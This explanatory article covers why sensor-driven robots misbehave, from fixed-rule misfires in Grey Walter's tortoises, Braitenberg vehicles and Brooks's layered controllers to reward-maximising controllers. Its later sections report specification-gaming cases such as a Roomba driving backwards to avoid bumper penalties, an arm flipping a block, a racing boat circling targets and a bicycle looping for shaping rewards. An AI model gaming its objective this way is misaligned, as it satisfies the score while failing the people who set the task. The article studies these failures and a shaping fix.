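# Reliability of sensor-driven behaviour in deployed robots: when stimulus-response rules produce unintended outcomes

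## How sensor-driven robots work, and two ways they go wrong

A sensor-driven robot moves according to what its sensors register, such as a bump, a patch of light, a distance or a tilt. Robot vacuums, robot lawnmowers and many toys work at least partly this way. Such a robot can do something nobody wanted even when every part works and it runs its program exactly as written.

Suppose a toy robot has a motion sensor, and its program repeats whatever movement has given the strongest reading so far. Waving an arm gives a weak reading, walking gives a stronger one, and falling gives the strongest. Once the toy has fallen, the program makes it fall again each time someone stands it up.

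No original report of such a toy has come to light. It is also missing from two collections where it would be expected to appear: *Specification Gaming Examples*, an archived copy of a public list of some sixty cases in which software met its stated aim in an unwanted way, and *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an earlier collection with readers' comments. Similar cases have been documented, but all of them were simulated. Karl Sims, who bred virtual creatures for speed in 1994, warned that they could reach high velocities simply by falling over. The programmer behind *Genetic Robots* scored simulated robots on how well they crossed a room, hoping for muscles that worked together, but got a tall stick that fell over. AI Weirdness, in *When algorithms surprise us* (2018), told a wider readership about a simulated robot that built itself into a tower and toppled. The toy story may have begun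 as a retelling of one of these simulations, though nothing shows that it did.

Stories about AI often change like this as they are retold. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces a tale about a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that an army trained to spot tanks, but which had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Versions differ on the decade, the photographs and whose tanks they were. The most likely origin is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the early 1960s, and nobody seems to have confirmed the suspicion behind it. Branwen advises people to drop the tale and use real cases. The toy robot can therefore illustrate a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that any real toy behaved this way.

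### The loop through the world

Take a robot vacuum. Behind its front bumper sits a switch that closes when the bumper touches something. On its underside a cliff sensor shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back, and at the top of a staircase very little does. A small computer, the controller, takes in both measurements and drives the wheels. The same cycle repeats for as long as the machine runs:

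1. Each sensor produces a sensor reading, which is simply a number. The bumper gives 0 or 1. The cliff sensor gives, say, something between 0 and 100.
2. The controller turns the readings into an action. The mapping from readings to actions is the robot's policy, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or a learning program arrived at it.
3. The motors carry out the action.
4. The vacuum is now somewhere else, with different floor beneath it and different furniture ahead, so the sensors produce new readings.

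Most of what can go wrong starts at the first step, because a sensor reading is distinct from the state of the world it is meant to indicate. The cliff sensor measures returned light, which the designer uses as a proxy for depth. Returned light usually tracks depth, but the controller receives only the light reading, so a staircase can affect the policy only through that reading.

The fourth step also matters because the robot's own movement helps to determine its next reading. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes this in a robot with a light sensor on each side. In one run, the robot starts out driving backwards. When light strikes the left sensor, it drives forwards while turning hard to the left. The turn takes the left sensor out of the light and brings the right one into it, and the robot keeps going forwards until that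 sensor goes dark as well. The lamp stays still throughout, so the robot ends the stimulus by responding to it.

### Rules and scores

Many policies consist of fixed rules, which are stimulus-response rules set by the designer. When the sensor reading meets a condition, the robot performs a set action. *Show-Me Training* describes such a rule for a two-wheeled robot with a touch sensor behind its front bumper. The robot drives straight until something hits the sensor, then stops, briefly runs one motor in reverse to back away on a curve, and drives on. A cliff rule has the same form but uses a threshold instead of a switch. If the returned light falls below some value, the robot stops and backs up.

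By contrast, designers select, train or program an optimising controller to make some score as high as possible, without having to write down what it should do when it meets the sofa. *A Perfectly Stupid Robot*, a hobbyist's account of a small machine called Zero, compares the two designs. Its example of a conventional program is a simple one that tells the robot to drive forward, turn left if the left light sensor fires, and turn right if the right one does. Zero starts instead with a long string of random data, most of which becomes its program. Each program runs for a while and receives a score, which in the prototype was the number of times it triggered a motion detector. The chip keeps the best-scoring program, makes several copies of it with small random changes, and begins the next round. After fifty generations, the maker reported "mad dribbling skills". The maker has never seen any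 of the programs and doubts that anyone could interpret one.

An optimising controller is built to raise a score called its objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more points, the objective is called the reward function. One machine can combine a reward function with a fixed rule. *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (2015) simulates a robot that picks its first move at random and then, for four moves, takes whichever known action earns the most reward. But the simulation blocks every forward move while either front sensor detects darkness. A blocked move leaves the robot in place and earns nothing, so learning cannot get it across a dark patch head-on.

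A robot's objective has to be something it can measure, but what the designer wants is often hard or expensive to measure. In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) identify this as one of the field's remaining challenges. Reward schemes need to help a robot explore without biasing the solution in undesirable ways, and to work on real machines without costly instruments. Designers therefore often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they want. In an imagined case from Conscious Entities' *Rules for robots* (2016), a designer who wants a clean office tells a robot to clean until it can see no mess. The robot closes its eyes, which satisfies the proxy of no visible mess without cleaning the office.

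Designers also have to choose a fallback action, such as stopping or pulling over, for when a robot detects a fault or a collision. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) describes a similar plan for falls, although the robot is meant to sit during its sessions and will probably never need it. A module checks the robot's balance at intervals. If the robot is losing its balance, the module interrupts any other behaviour and starts a movement to limit the damage. Afterwards the robot says it has been a little clumsy. This is also a fixed rule, and it depends on the balance reading just as the vacuum's cliff rule depends on returned light.

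The robot in the therapy room and the vacuum in the living room are both deployed robots, meaning that they work outside the laboratory among people who did not build them. Those people rarely know what the sensors measure, so they may not realise that rearranging the furniture or buying a new rug could change how the robot behaves.

### Misfires, gaming and broken sensors

A misfire happens when a fixed rule acts, or fails to act, because the sensor reading does not mean what the designer assumed. For example, a black rug can absorb much of the infrared light from a robot vacuum's cliff sensor. If so little light returns that the reading drops below its threshold, the vacuum backs away from a flat floor. The sensor has measured the light correctly and the controller has applied the rule correctly, but the designer assumed that little returned light means a drop, which was true only of the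 floors they had in mind. Conversely, stray light reaching the sensor at a real edge could keep the reading above the threshold, and the vacuum would drive on.

Specification gaming means meeting the objective as written without achieving what the designer intended (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Krakovna and colleagues' main example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, so the arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised its bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues blame the designers' specification of the task and find no flaw in the learning algorithm, which did what such algorithms are designed to do.

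*Specification Gaming Examples* records a post by someone writing as Custard Smingleigh, who connected a neural network to a Roomba, rewarding speed and penalising contact with the bumper sensors. The aim was for the vacuum to find its way around without bumping into things. Instead, it learned to drive backwards, because "there are no bumpers on the back". Driving backwards still earned the reward for speed, but rear collisions triggered no sensor and so brought no penalty. The vacuum may have hit the furniture as often as before, even though bumper contacts, the proxy for collisions, fell to zero. A single post with no log is weak evidence that this happened as described, though the mechanism requires nothing unusual.

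The same list includes a case from Peter Vamplew's published work with Lego robots, dated 2004. His line-following robot could only turn left, turn right or go forward, and it received a reward for staying on the track. It learned to creep backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid the curve ahead.

Newer robots do this too. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which the researchers rewarded a humanoid for bracing with its arms during a fall. The robot pushed its arms straight against the ground, which would probably break a real robot's joints. Bracing was meant to limit damage, but the reward was for the bracing itself.

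A misfire occurs when a fixed rule is applied in a situation the designer did not foresee, whereas gaming occurs when a behaviour the designer did not foresee scores higher than the wanted one. Training or selection favours higher-scoring policies, so it tends to find such a behaviour if one exists and is within reach. A robot encounters the rug by accident, but the Roomba came to drive in reverse because the reward favoured it. Whether any of this amounts to the robot having a goal is a separate question. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduces the master list, reserves the term for behaviours that are clearly hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal, a distinction that takes some judgement. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the more general problem of ensuring that a specification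 results in the behaviour the designer wants as a key challenge for machine learning research.

A broken sensor is a separate problem from these two. If dust jams the bumper switch or a wire comes loose, the measurement itself is wrong, and cleaning or replacing the part fixes it. Such repairs would not help with the black rug or with a reward that ignores the back of the machine. Faults and gaming can also combine. An entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a learning agent that was supposed to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. Because of a bug in the environment, pressing an object against the sensor in a particular way left the sensor active after contact had ended. The agent learned to press that way because the objective rewarded the false reading.

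### What can count as evidence

A robot vacuum may back away from a flat floor because dust covers its cliff sensor or because the sensor is over a black rug. Someone watching can't tell which, because they can't see the sensor reading. Some kinds of evidence about robot failures carry more weight than others, largely because the observer could see the reading, the robot's policy and the state of the world together.

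Theorists set all the conditions in their arguments, so they can draw firm conclusions about what must happen when those conditions hold, but not about how often real machines meet them. Experiments can show such conclusions to be wrong. *Lego robots, social science and the experimental method* (Good Authority, 2010) retells a story about a lecturer who programmed a Lego robot with a simple learning rule so that it would learn to slow down before walls. Because he had written the rule himself, he thought he could predict the behaviour, and he drew the learning curve he expected his students to measure. Their results were less simple. Experimenters can also repeat a trial and change one thing at a time, though many work in simulation, and simulators have loopholes of their own. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

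Product tests use the machines that people buy, so they avoid the concerns about simulators. A tester can lay a black rug in front of ten robot vacuums and record what each one does, but usually can't see the program and has to infer the rule from the behaviour.

Owners, staff and bystanders see robots in real, cluttered homes, shops and streets, and may notice things that no tester thought to try. Their reports overrepresent strange behaviour, because people seldom post about a vacuum that cleaned the hall as expected. They also usually see only the behaviour and guess at its cause. Smingleigh, unusually, had set up the robot's reward and could say what it was.

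Official investigators can often obtain evidence that bystanders lack, such as recorded sensor data, software versions and the engineers' testimony. But they generally arrive after an injury or a suspected defect, so even a thorough report may explain a single failure without showing how common such failures are. Researchers can also study how designers write objectives before any robot has moved. They can watch a person turn an intention into a score and see what gets left out, but they have to run the resulting robot to learn whether the omission matters.

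## Why fixed rules misfire: the theory

A few fixed rules can produce behaviour that nobody planned. The reasons are easiest to see in very simple machines, where one can trace every connection between sensor and motor. Researchers have built or imagined such machines since about 1950.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

By the end of 1949, William Grey Walter was showing journalists two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Walter studied the brain's electrical activity at a neurological institute in Bristol. He could not build a model with as many parts as a brain, so he set out to test how much behaviour a few parts could produce if they interacted freely. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* uses Walter's unpublished notes and photographs to reconstruct how the tortoises worked.

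Each tortoise had two vacuum tubes, which amplified the signal from a photocell. The photocell sat above the front wheel and turned with it, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. One motor drove the wheel and another steered it. The circuit amounted to four fixed rules:

- In the dark, the steering motor turns the wheel continuously while the drive motor runs at half speed, and the tortoise loops its way across the floor.
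- When moderate light reaches the photocell, the steering motor stops and the drive motor goes to full speed. The tortoise usually sets off slightly to one side of the lamp. Once the light slips out of the photocell's view, steering resumes until the photocell catches it again, and each correction leaves the tortoise closer to the right heading.
- When the light is very bright, the steering motor restarts while the drive motor stays at full speed, so the tortoise veers away.
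- When something pushes the shell, a contact closes and the tubes stop amplifying the light signal. Instead they switch the motors back and forth about once a second, and the tortoise butts and turns until it comes free.

Walter wrote that his robot tortoise steered toward an optimum amount of light, unlike a controller built to maximise a sensor reading. Holland is less sure that the photographs show this. A tortoise circling a lamp at a distance may be steering away from bright light, or it may keep missing the lamp.

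Some of the tortoises' behaviour matched none of the four rules. If light, movable objects stood between a tortoise and a lamp, the tortoise butted them aside and sometimes left them neatly against the wall. Walter points out in his notes that this looks like sensible tidying but comes from elementary reflexes interacting.

The best-known example involves a mirror. Each tortoise had a small headlamp, which Walter had added as an indicator of its internal state. The lamp was on the same circuit as the steering motor and lit only while that motor ran. When the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, the circuit stopped the steering motor and the lamp went out. The reflection then disappeared, so the motor restarted, the lamp came back on, and the cycle repeated. Walter described the tortoise jigging in front of the mirror like "a clumsy Narcissus", and suggested that a biologist who saw an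 animal do this might credit it with recognising itself. In a talk quoted in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he admitted that the behaviour had surprised its makers, although they should have been able to predict it.

The circuit easily explains the flickering, but the evidence that it produced a visible dance is weak. In the surviving photograph, Elsie carries a candle to trace its path. The candle is much brighter than the headlamp and stays lit when the steering stops. Holland thinks the picture more likely shows Elsie approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* also reports a comment from a Bristol laboratory that people working with replica tortoises there could not satisfactorily reproduce the dance.

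### Braitenberg's vehicles

Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary machines that are simpler still. One family has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. A wire runs from each sensor to one motor, and the light reading directly sets the motor's speed. The designer chooses whether each wire runs straight back or crosses to the other side, and whether more light makes the motor run faster or slower.

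Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and to its left. The left sensor is nearer, so it might read 0.8 while the right one reads 0.4. If more light means more speed, each motor runs at the value it receives. If more light means less speed, it runs at 1 minus that value. A vehicle turns towards the side of its slower wheel, which gives four results:

| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of more light | Left wheel | Right wheel | Result |
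|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | straight | faster | 0.8 | 0.4 | turns right, away from the lamp |
| 2b | crossed | faster | 0.4 | 0.8 | turns left, towards the lamp, and speeds up |
| 3a | straight | slower | 0.2 | 0.6 | turns left, towards the lamp, and slows down |
| 3b | crossed | slower | 0.6 | 0.2 | turns right, away from the lamp, and may wander off |

Braitenberg gave these behaviours names such as fear, aggression and love, partly to show how readily people use such words. A University of Sussex lecture quotes him as saying that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves." He also argued that working out a machine's wiring from its behaviour is much harder than building a machine that behaves that way.

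Even these vehicles can misfire. When the lamp is directly ahead, both sensors of vehicle 2a give the same reading, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the vehicle drives straight at the lamp. A designer who had tested the wiring only with lamps off to one side would think it reliably avoided them.

A second problem appears when somebody builds the vehicles, because the same sensor reading can have different causes. *Learning Computing with Robots*, a programming textbook, uses a small classroom robot whose light sensors give high readings in the dark and low ones in bright light. The program treats its first reading as the darkest the room will get, and sets the motor speed to 1 minus the ratio of the current reading to the first. If the first reading is 200, the robot stands still until someone shines a torch at it. But if someone opens the blinds and the reading falls to 100, the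 speed becomes 0.5 and the robot drives off without a torch, even though the program is working as written.

It's less clear how far people can predict such behaviour. Braitenberg also imagined a vehicle whose motors speed up with more light, then slow down once the light passes a certain level. It might approach a lamp, turn away and circle back, over and over. According to the Sussex lecture, the results of such wiring are impossible to predict without running the vehicle. However, UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* reports on a later book by Yoshimi and Hatton that works out mathematically, over 250 pages, how Braitenberg's vehicles meander and spiral. At least some of the surprises would therefore be predictable with enough calculation, though few designers of household robots would attempt it.

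### Brooks's layers, and the case against a model

In the early 1980s, most researchers wanted a robot to build a model of its surroundings from sensor data, use the model to make a plan, and carry out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports that planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and that one unexpected result could leave the robot carrying out the remaining steps in the wrong place.

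*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed building the controller in layers. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything. It treats every object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and it halts the robot if something is dead ahead. The next layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so. A third layer picks out distant places that look reachable and sends the robot towards them. Each layer keeps running when the designer adds another on top, and the upper layer takes over by replacing signals inside the lower one.

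Brooks tested this in a laboratory and a machine room, using a robot with twelve sonars. It ran for some hours without a collision, although he notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Two people could herd the robot through doorways when only its lowest layer was running.

Brooks went on to argue that most intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because a stored model can go out of date while a robot that keeps consulting its sensors always has current information. Gat quotes the slogan "The world is its own best model." Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, sums up the theory as exchanging representation for control. A creature that looks in the right place at the right time doesn't need to store a description of what is there. The 1986 design was less radical, since it included a future layer for building maps. *Intelligence without Representation*,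 a historical review, quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often attacked him for advocating no representation whatsoever.

Gat replies that the robot can consult the world only through its sensors, which are unreliable. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse the way a mirror reflects light, so that no echo comes back. The wall then disappears from the readings, and the robot may drive into it. A robot with some memory could remember that there was a wall a moment ago and treat it as still there. Without memory, the robot has nothing to compare the current reading with, so it cannot notice that "no echo", which meant open floor a second earlier, now means a wall at an awkward angle.

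Kirsh argues more broadly that creatures without concepts are limited in what they can do, though he grants that they can wander and avoid obstacles very well. For him, having a concept includes being able to find what stays the same across different contexts.

Gat's point seems right, but memory brings back the problem Brooks wanted to avoid. What the robot remembers as a wall may have been a closed door that somebody has since opened. Gat accepts this, and recommends that the lowest level of a controller store as little as possible and discard it after a fixed time, so that any mistake is short-lived. He also asks designers to write routines that detect when they have failed, instead of trying to write ones that never fail. One component of Brooks's own robot already did this crudely. If the robot sat idle for a few seconds, the component started a search for somewhere new to go, without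 identifying why the robot had stopped.

### Identical readings that need different actions

A controller that acts only on its current reading must do the same thing whenever that reading is the same. If *r(s)* is the reading that a situation *s* produces and *π* is the policy, the robot's action is *π(r(s))*. If stairs and dark carpet produce the same reading, *r(stairs) = r(carpet)*, then *π(r(stairs)) = π(r(carpet))*. The robot backs away from both or drives onto both, and no change to the policy can make it treat them differently.

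Adjusting the threshold doesn't help either. Suppose the cliff sensor on a robot vacuum reads 3 out of 100 at the top of the stairs and also 3 on a dark carpet. With a threshold of 10, the vacuum stops at both. With a threshold of 2, it keeps going at both. If the two ranges only partly overlap, the designer can at least choose between errors. For example, if stairs read from 0 to 5 and the carpet from 3 to 12, a vacuum with a threshold of 6 stops at every staircase but sometimes stops on the carpet too. With a threshold of 3, it never stops on the carpet but drives down some of the stairs.

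Identical readings from two situations cause trouble only when the situations need different actions, as stairs and carpet do. The contact under the tortoise's shell closed both when the tortoise hit something and when a steep slope tipped the shell. Walter treated slopes as a subtler kind of obstacle, and backing off and turning was a reasonable response to either.

To separate the two cases, the controller needs more information that differs between them, which might come from another sensor or from a memory of having crossed the same patch of floor safely. Context also matters when the sensors work correctly. Gat quotes Hartley, an earlier critic of Brooks's layers, who had tried to let a robot's behaviours coordinate only through their effects on the world. This mostly failed because very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on what the robot was doing.

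### Rules that balance

Two rules that are sensible on their own can produce a useless result together. In Brooks's tests, a sonar error sometimes led the robot to choose a destination on the far side of a wall. The upper layer pulled the robot towards the destination while the lower layer pushed it away from the wall. At some distance from the wall the two forces cancelled out, and the robot stayed there, "defeated by the obstacle" in Brooks's words.

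The robot ends up in such a spot because the pull towards the destination and the push from the wall balance there. Suppose the pull has a constant strength of 1. In Brooks's design the push from an object falls with the square of the distance, so let it be 4/*d*², where *d* is the distance to the wall in feet. The two are equal when *d* is 2. At 3 feet the push is only about 0.44, so the robot moves closer. At 1 foot the push is 4, so it backs off. Wherever the robot starts along that line, the rules move it towards the 2-foot mark. Brooks's controller also ignored very small net forces, so the robot could stop just short of it.

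If the controller has no such dead zone, or if its rules switch abruptly, the robot may keep moving without making progress. *Runaround*, a course notebook, is named after an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot is ordered to fetch selenium, but gases around the selenium pool threaten to damage it. The notebook simulates this conflict with two rules, one that steers towards a bright patch and another that steers away once the light reading gets too high. The simulated robot approached, turned away and approached again, then began to thrash between left and right. Robots can get stuck in corners in a similar way, a tendency the Sussex lecture calls the Achilles heel of Braitenberg's vehicles. When the robot turns away from one wall, its other side moves closer to the second wall, so it turns back again.

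A robot that can choose between two equal stimuli may still fail to settle on either. Walter's tortoises could choose between two equal lamps because the rotating photocell always caught one before the other. Walter compared the situation to that of Buridan's ass, the animal in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. His tortoise went to one lamp, left it because the light was too bright, then did the same at the other. According to a commentary written to accompany the photographs, it would go on circling between them until something else attracted it or it ran out of power.

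A strict order of priority removes some conflicts because it lets only one rule act at a time. In the tortoise's circuit, for example, contact with the shell overrode any response to light. But someone has to choose the order in advance, and Hartley argued in criticising Brooks's layers that the right order can depend on the situation.

### Actions that change the reading

A rule is usually useful because the robot's action changes its next reading. A vacuum that backs away from the stairs gets a normal cliff reading again. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that the response reduces whatever triggered it. Braitenberg's vehicle 3a has it too. As the vehicle approaches the lamp, the increasing light slows both motors until the vehicle stops.

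Vehicle 2b has positive feedback instead. It speeds up as the light gets stronger, which brings it closer to the lamp and makes the light stronger still. University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* describes the vehicle eventually running into the lamp. Vehicles 2b and 3a both turn towards a lamp on the left, so a test of steering alone would not reveal the difference.

A fixed rule can also misfire when the action changes the sensor reading but not the state of the world that the designer cares about. The tortoise at the mirror put out its own headlamp, so the light disappeared although the tortoise had gone nowhere. When two tortoises faced each other, each stopped steering when it saw the other's lamp, which put out its own lamp and removed the light the other was responding to. Elsie also carried a candle for the photographs, and on its way to a distant candle it spent some time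 pursuing the reflection of its own in a polished fire-screen.

*Learning Computing with Robots* describes a simple robot called Indecisive, which drives forwards when its sensor detects light and backwards when it doesn't. At the edge of a shadow, it repeatedly drives into the dark and backs out into the light. A vacuum could do the same at the border of a black rug. Its cliff rule makes it back up, the reading returns to normal on the pale floor, and the vacuum drives onto the rug again. After each retreat, the reading is what the designer expected after an escape from a staircase, so the cliff readings can't distinguish the false alarm from a real escape.

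### Why checking again may not help

Whether a robot can avoid false alarms by checking more than once depends on why its readings are wrong. Brooks distinguishes normal sensor error from cases in which the measurement conditions put a sensor outside its "domain of applicability".

A sensor that is rarely wrong can still cause frequent false stops if it is checked often. Suppose a vacuum checks its cliff sensor 10 times a second, and that on ordinary floor the sensor wrongly reports a drop once in every 10,000 checks. There are 36,000 checks in an hour, so the vacuum will make an average of 36,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3.6 false stops an hour.

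Now suppose the designer changes the rule so that the vacuum stops only after three reports of a drop in a row. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false report makes the next no more likely, the chance that any three consecutive checks are all wrong is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000.

With about 36,000 sets of three consecutive checks in an hour, this gives roughly 0.00000004 false stops an hour, or one in about 3,000 years of continuous running. The second and third checks delay the stop at real stairs by a fifth of a second, in which a vacuum moving at 30 centimetres a second travels another 6 centimetres.

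The new rule does not help on a dark carpet. The checks are a tenth of a second apart, so the sensor is still over the carpet for the second and third, and all three falsely report a drop. Because each false report is certain, the chance of three in a row is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the vacuum stops as it did before, only slightly later. Requiring thirty checks instead of three would not prevent this.

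Multiplying 1/10,000 by itself was the mistake in the calculation. The second factor should be the chance of a false report *given that the previous report was false*, which equals 1/10,000 only if the errors are independent. A small departure from independence can greatly increase the number of false stops. If just one false report in ten has a lasting cause, so that the next two checks are also false, the vacuum makes about 0.36 false stops an hour. That is a tenth of the rate with a single check, but about ten million times the rate estimated by assuming independence. The same reasoning applies to any machine that acts on repeated readings, such as a car that brakes for obstacles or a robot mower that stops for them.

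Repeated readings remove errors that come and go between checks, but not errors whose cause persists through all of them. Adding more sensors of the same kind has the same limitation, since four infrared cliff sensors over one dark carpet will all report a drop. A second sensor that works on a different principle helps more, because whatever causes an error in one is less likely to affect the other. Brooks cites work by Anita Flynn that combined sonar, which measured distance fairly accurately but over a wide angle, with infrared, which was poor at distance but precise about direction.

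Even different sensors can err for the same reason if they rely on the same battery or amplifier. In Walter's robot tortoises, the light signal was amplified less as the battery weakened, so a lamp bright enough to repel a freshly charged tortoise no longer repelled one with a low battery. Walter tried to use this by putting a lamp inside the charging hutch, so that only a tortoise that needed charging would go in. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked.

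## Why a robot that maximises a reading may do the wrong thing

Unlike the designer of a fixed rule, the designer of an optimising controller chooses only a score. Two scores that sound alike can reward opposite behaviour, even when both use the same sensor.

### The toy robot in numbers

Suppose the designer of the toy robot that keeps falling over wants it to be lively, and so rewards it for movement. All of the numbers here are assumptions:

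- The toy contains an accelerometer, a sensor that measures acceleration in units of *g*. It reads 1 g when the toy stands still.
- The controller takes 100 readings a second, and the sensor reports nothing above 8 g.
- While the toy walks, the readings differ from 1 g by 0.3 g on average and by 0.5 g at most.
- In a fall, the toy drops freely for 0.30 metres.

The controller scores each reading by how far it is from 1 g. A drop of 0.30 metres takes √(2 × 0.30 ÷ 9.8), or about 0.25 seconds, which gives 25 readings. An accelerometer in free fall reads 0 because nothing is holding it up, so each of those readings scores 1 g. When the toy hits the floor, one reading reaches the limit of 8 g and scores 7 g. After that, the toy lies still and its readings score 0.

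The designer still has to decide how to combine these differences into an objective. Adding them over a minute gives 100 × 60 × 0.3 = 1,800 for walking and 25 × 1 + 7 = 32 for a single fall. Taking only the largest difference gives 0.5 for walking and 7 for the fall.

| Objective | Walking for a minute | One fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | 1,800 | 32 |
| Largest single difference | 0.5 | 7 |

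Both objectives are plausible ways to specify "move a lot", but one makes the toy walk and the other makes it fall to the floor.

The fall can produce the largest difference even if the sensor misses the impact. A toy might hit a wooden floor and come to rest within a few thousandths of a second, so a sensor that takes a reading every hundredth of a second could miss it. Readings taken during the drop would still differ from the reading at rest by 1 g, twice the most that walking produces. If the toy toppled over its own feet instead of dropping freely, those readings would differ by less, and the impact would matter more.

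Maximising the sum is not entirely safe either. Walking scores 30 points a second, while a fall scores 32 points in about a quarter of a second. Falling scores less over the minute only because the toy then spends time on the floor. A toy that walks for almost the whole minute and falls at the very end scores about 1,824, which beats walking throughout. If the toy had a spring that stood it up within 0.8 seconds of each fall, falling repeatedly would also beat walking. A designer who compared a minute of walking with one fall would miss both problems.

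### Rewarding a step on the way

The toy's designer rewarded something that was only loosely related to liveliness. Rewarding something that does help can also cause problems. A robot that starts out moving at random may never score a goal, so a reward for goals alone gives it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, which is called reward shaping.

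David Andre and Astro Teller reportedly rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* cites a personal communication from the two researchers to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the story is second-hand.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller describe a simulated team they built for a 1998 competition. They don't mention the vibrating robot, but their scoring would have given it little credit, because a player was rewarded for a kick only if the ball then rolled out of kicking range. They also scaled the rewards so that each one outweighed all the less important ones combined. Getting near the ball was worth at most a thousandth of a point, kicking it a hundredth, and keeping it in the other team's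 half a tenth, while a goal was worth one point. Kicking could therefore help a team that had not yet learned to score, but no amount of kicking could make up for a missed goal.

The best-documented case of this kind involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a learning program to balance the bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near where it had started. The program earned rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and was not punished on the part that led away. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* changes the size of the circles in its retelling, calling them "tiny".

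Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a small numerical example. The bicycle is four moves from the goal. An ordinary move loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To help the program learn, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each of the first three forward moves, so each now earns 2. Moving back still loses 1.

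Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a move forward followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. Doing this once before setting off raises the total to 107, and doing it a hundred times raises it to 206. With no time limit, another detour always raises the score, so maximising the score means putting off arrival indefinitely.

The same problem can arise when someone else wrote the reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained a program on a boat-racing video game whose score came from hitting targets along the course. They assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

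### Bonuses that cancel out

The bicycle's designers could have fixed the problem by charging for riding away exactly what they paid for riding towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

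*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. If γ is 1, there is no discounting, and the bonus is the rise in potential.

Klassen applies this to the bicycle without discounting, assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions before the goal. A forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, one for each wasted move.

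The bonuses cancel in the same way around any loop. If the bicycle goes from A to B to C and back to A, they add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so whatever potentials the designer chooses, they give the robot no extra reward for going in circles.

With discounting, the bonuses around a loop need not add up to zero, but they still cannot change which policy is best. Suppose the robot passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. Its discounted bonuses are

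[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). As the robot keeps going, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). The bonuses therefore change the total by the same amount for every policy that starts in the same state, so the differences between those policies' totals stay the same.

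For tasks without discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and that this state have a potential of zero. In the bicycle example, the goal has a potential of 9, the same as the position before it. The designer can make this zero by subtracting 9 from every potential, which changes none of the bonuses.

The 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proves a partial converse. Any other change to the reward function, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer can assume more about the robot's surroundings. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the main result in 1975.

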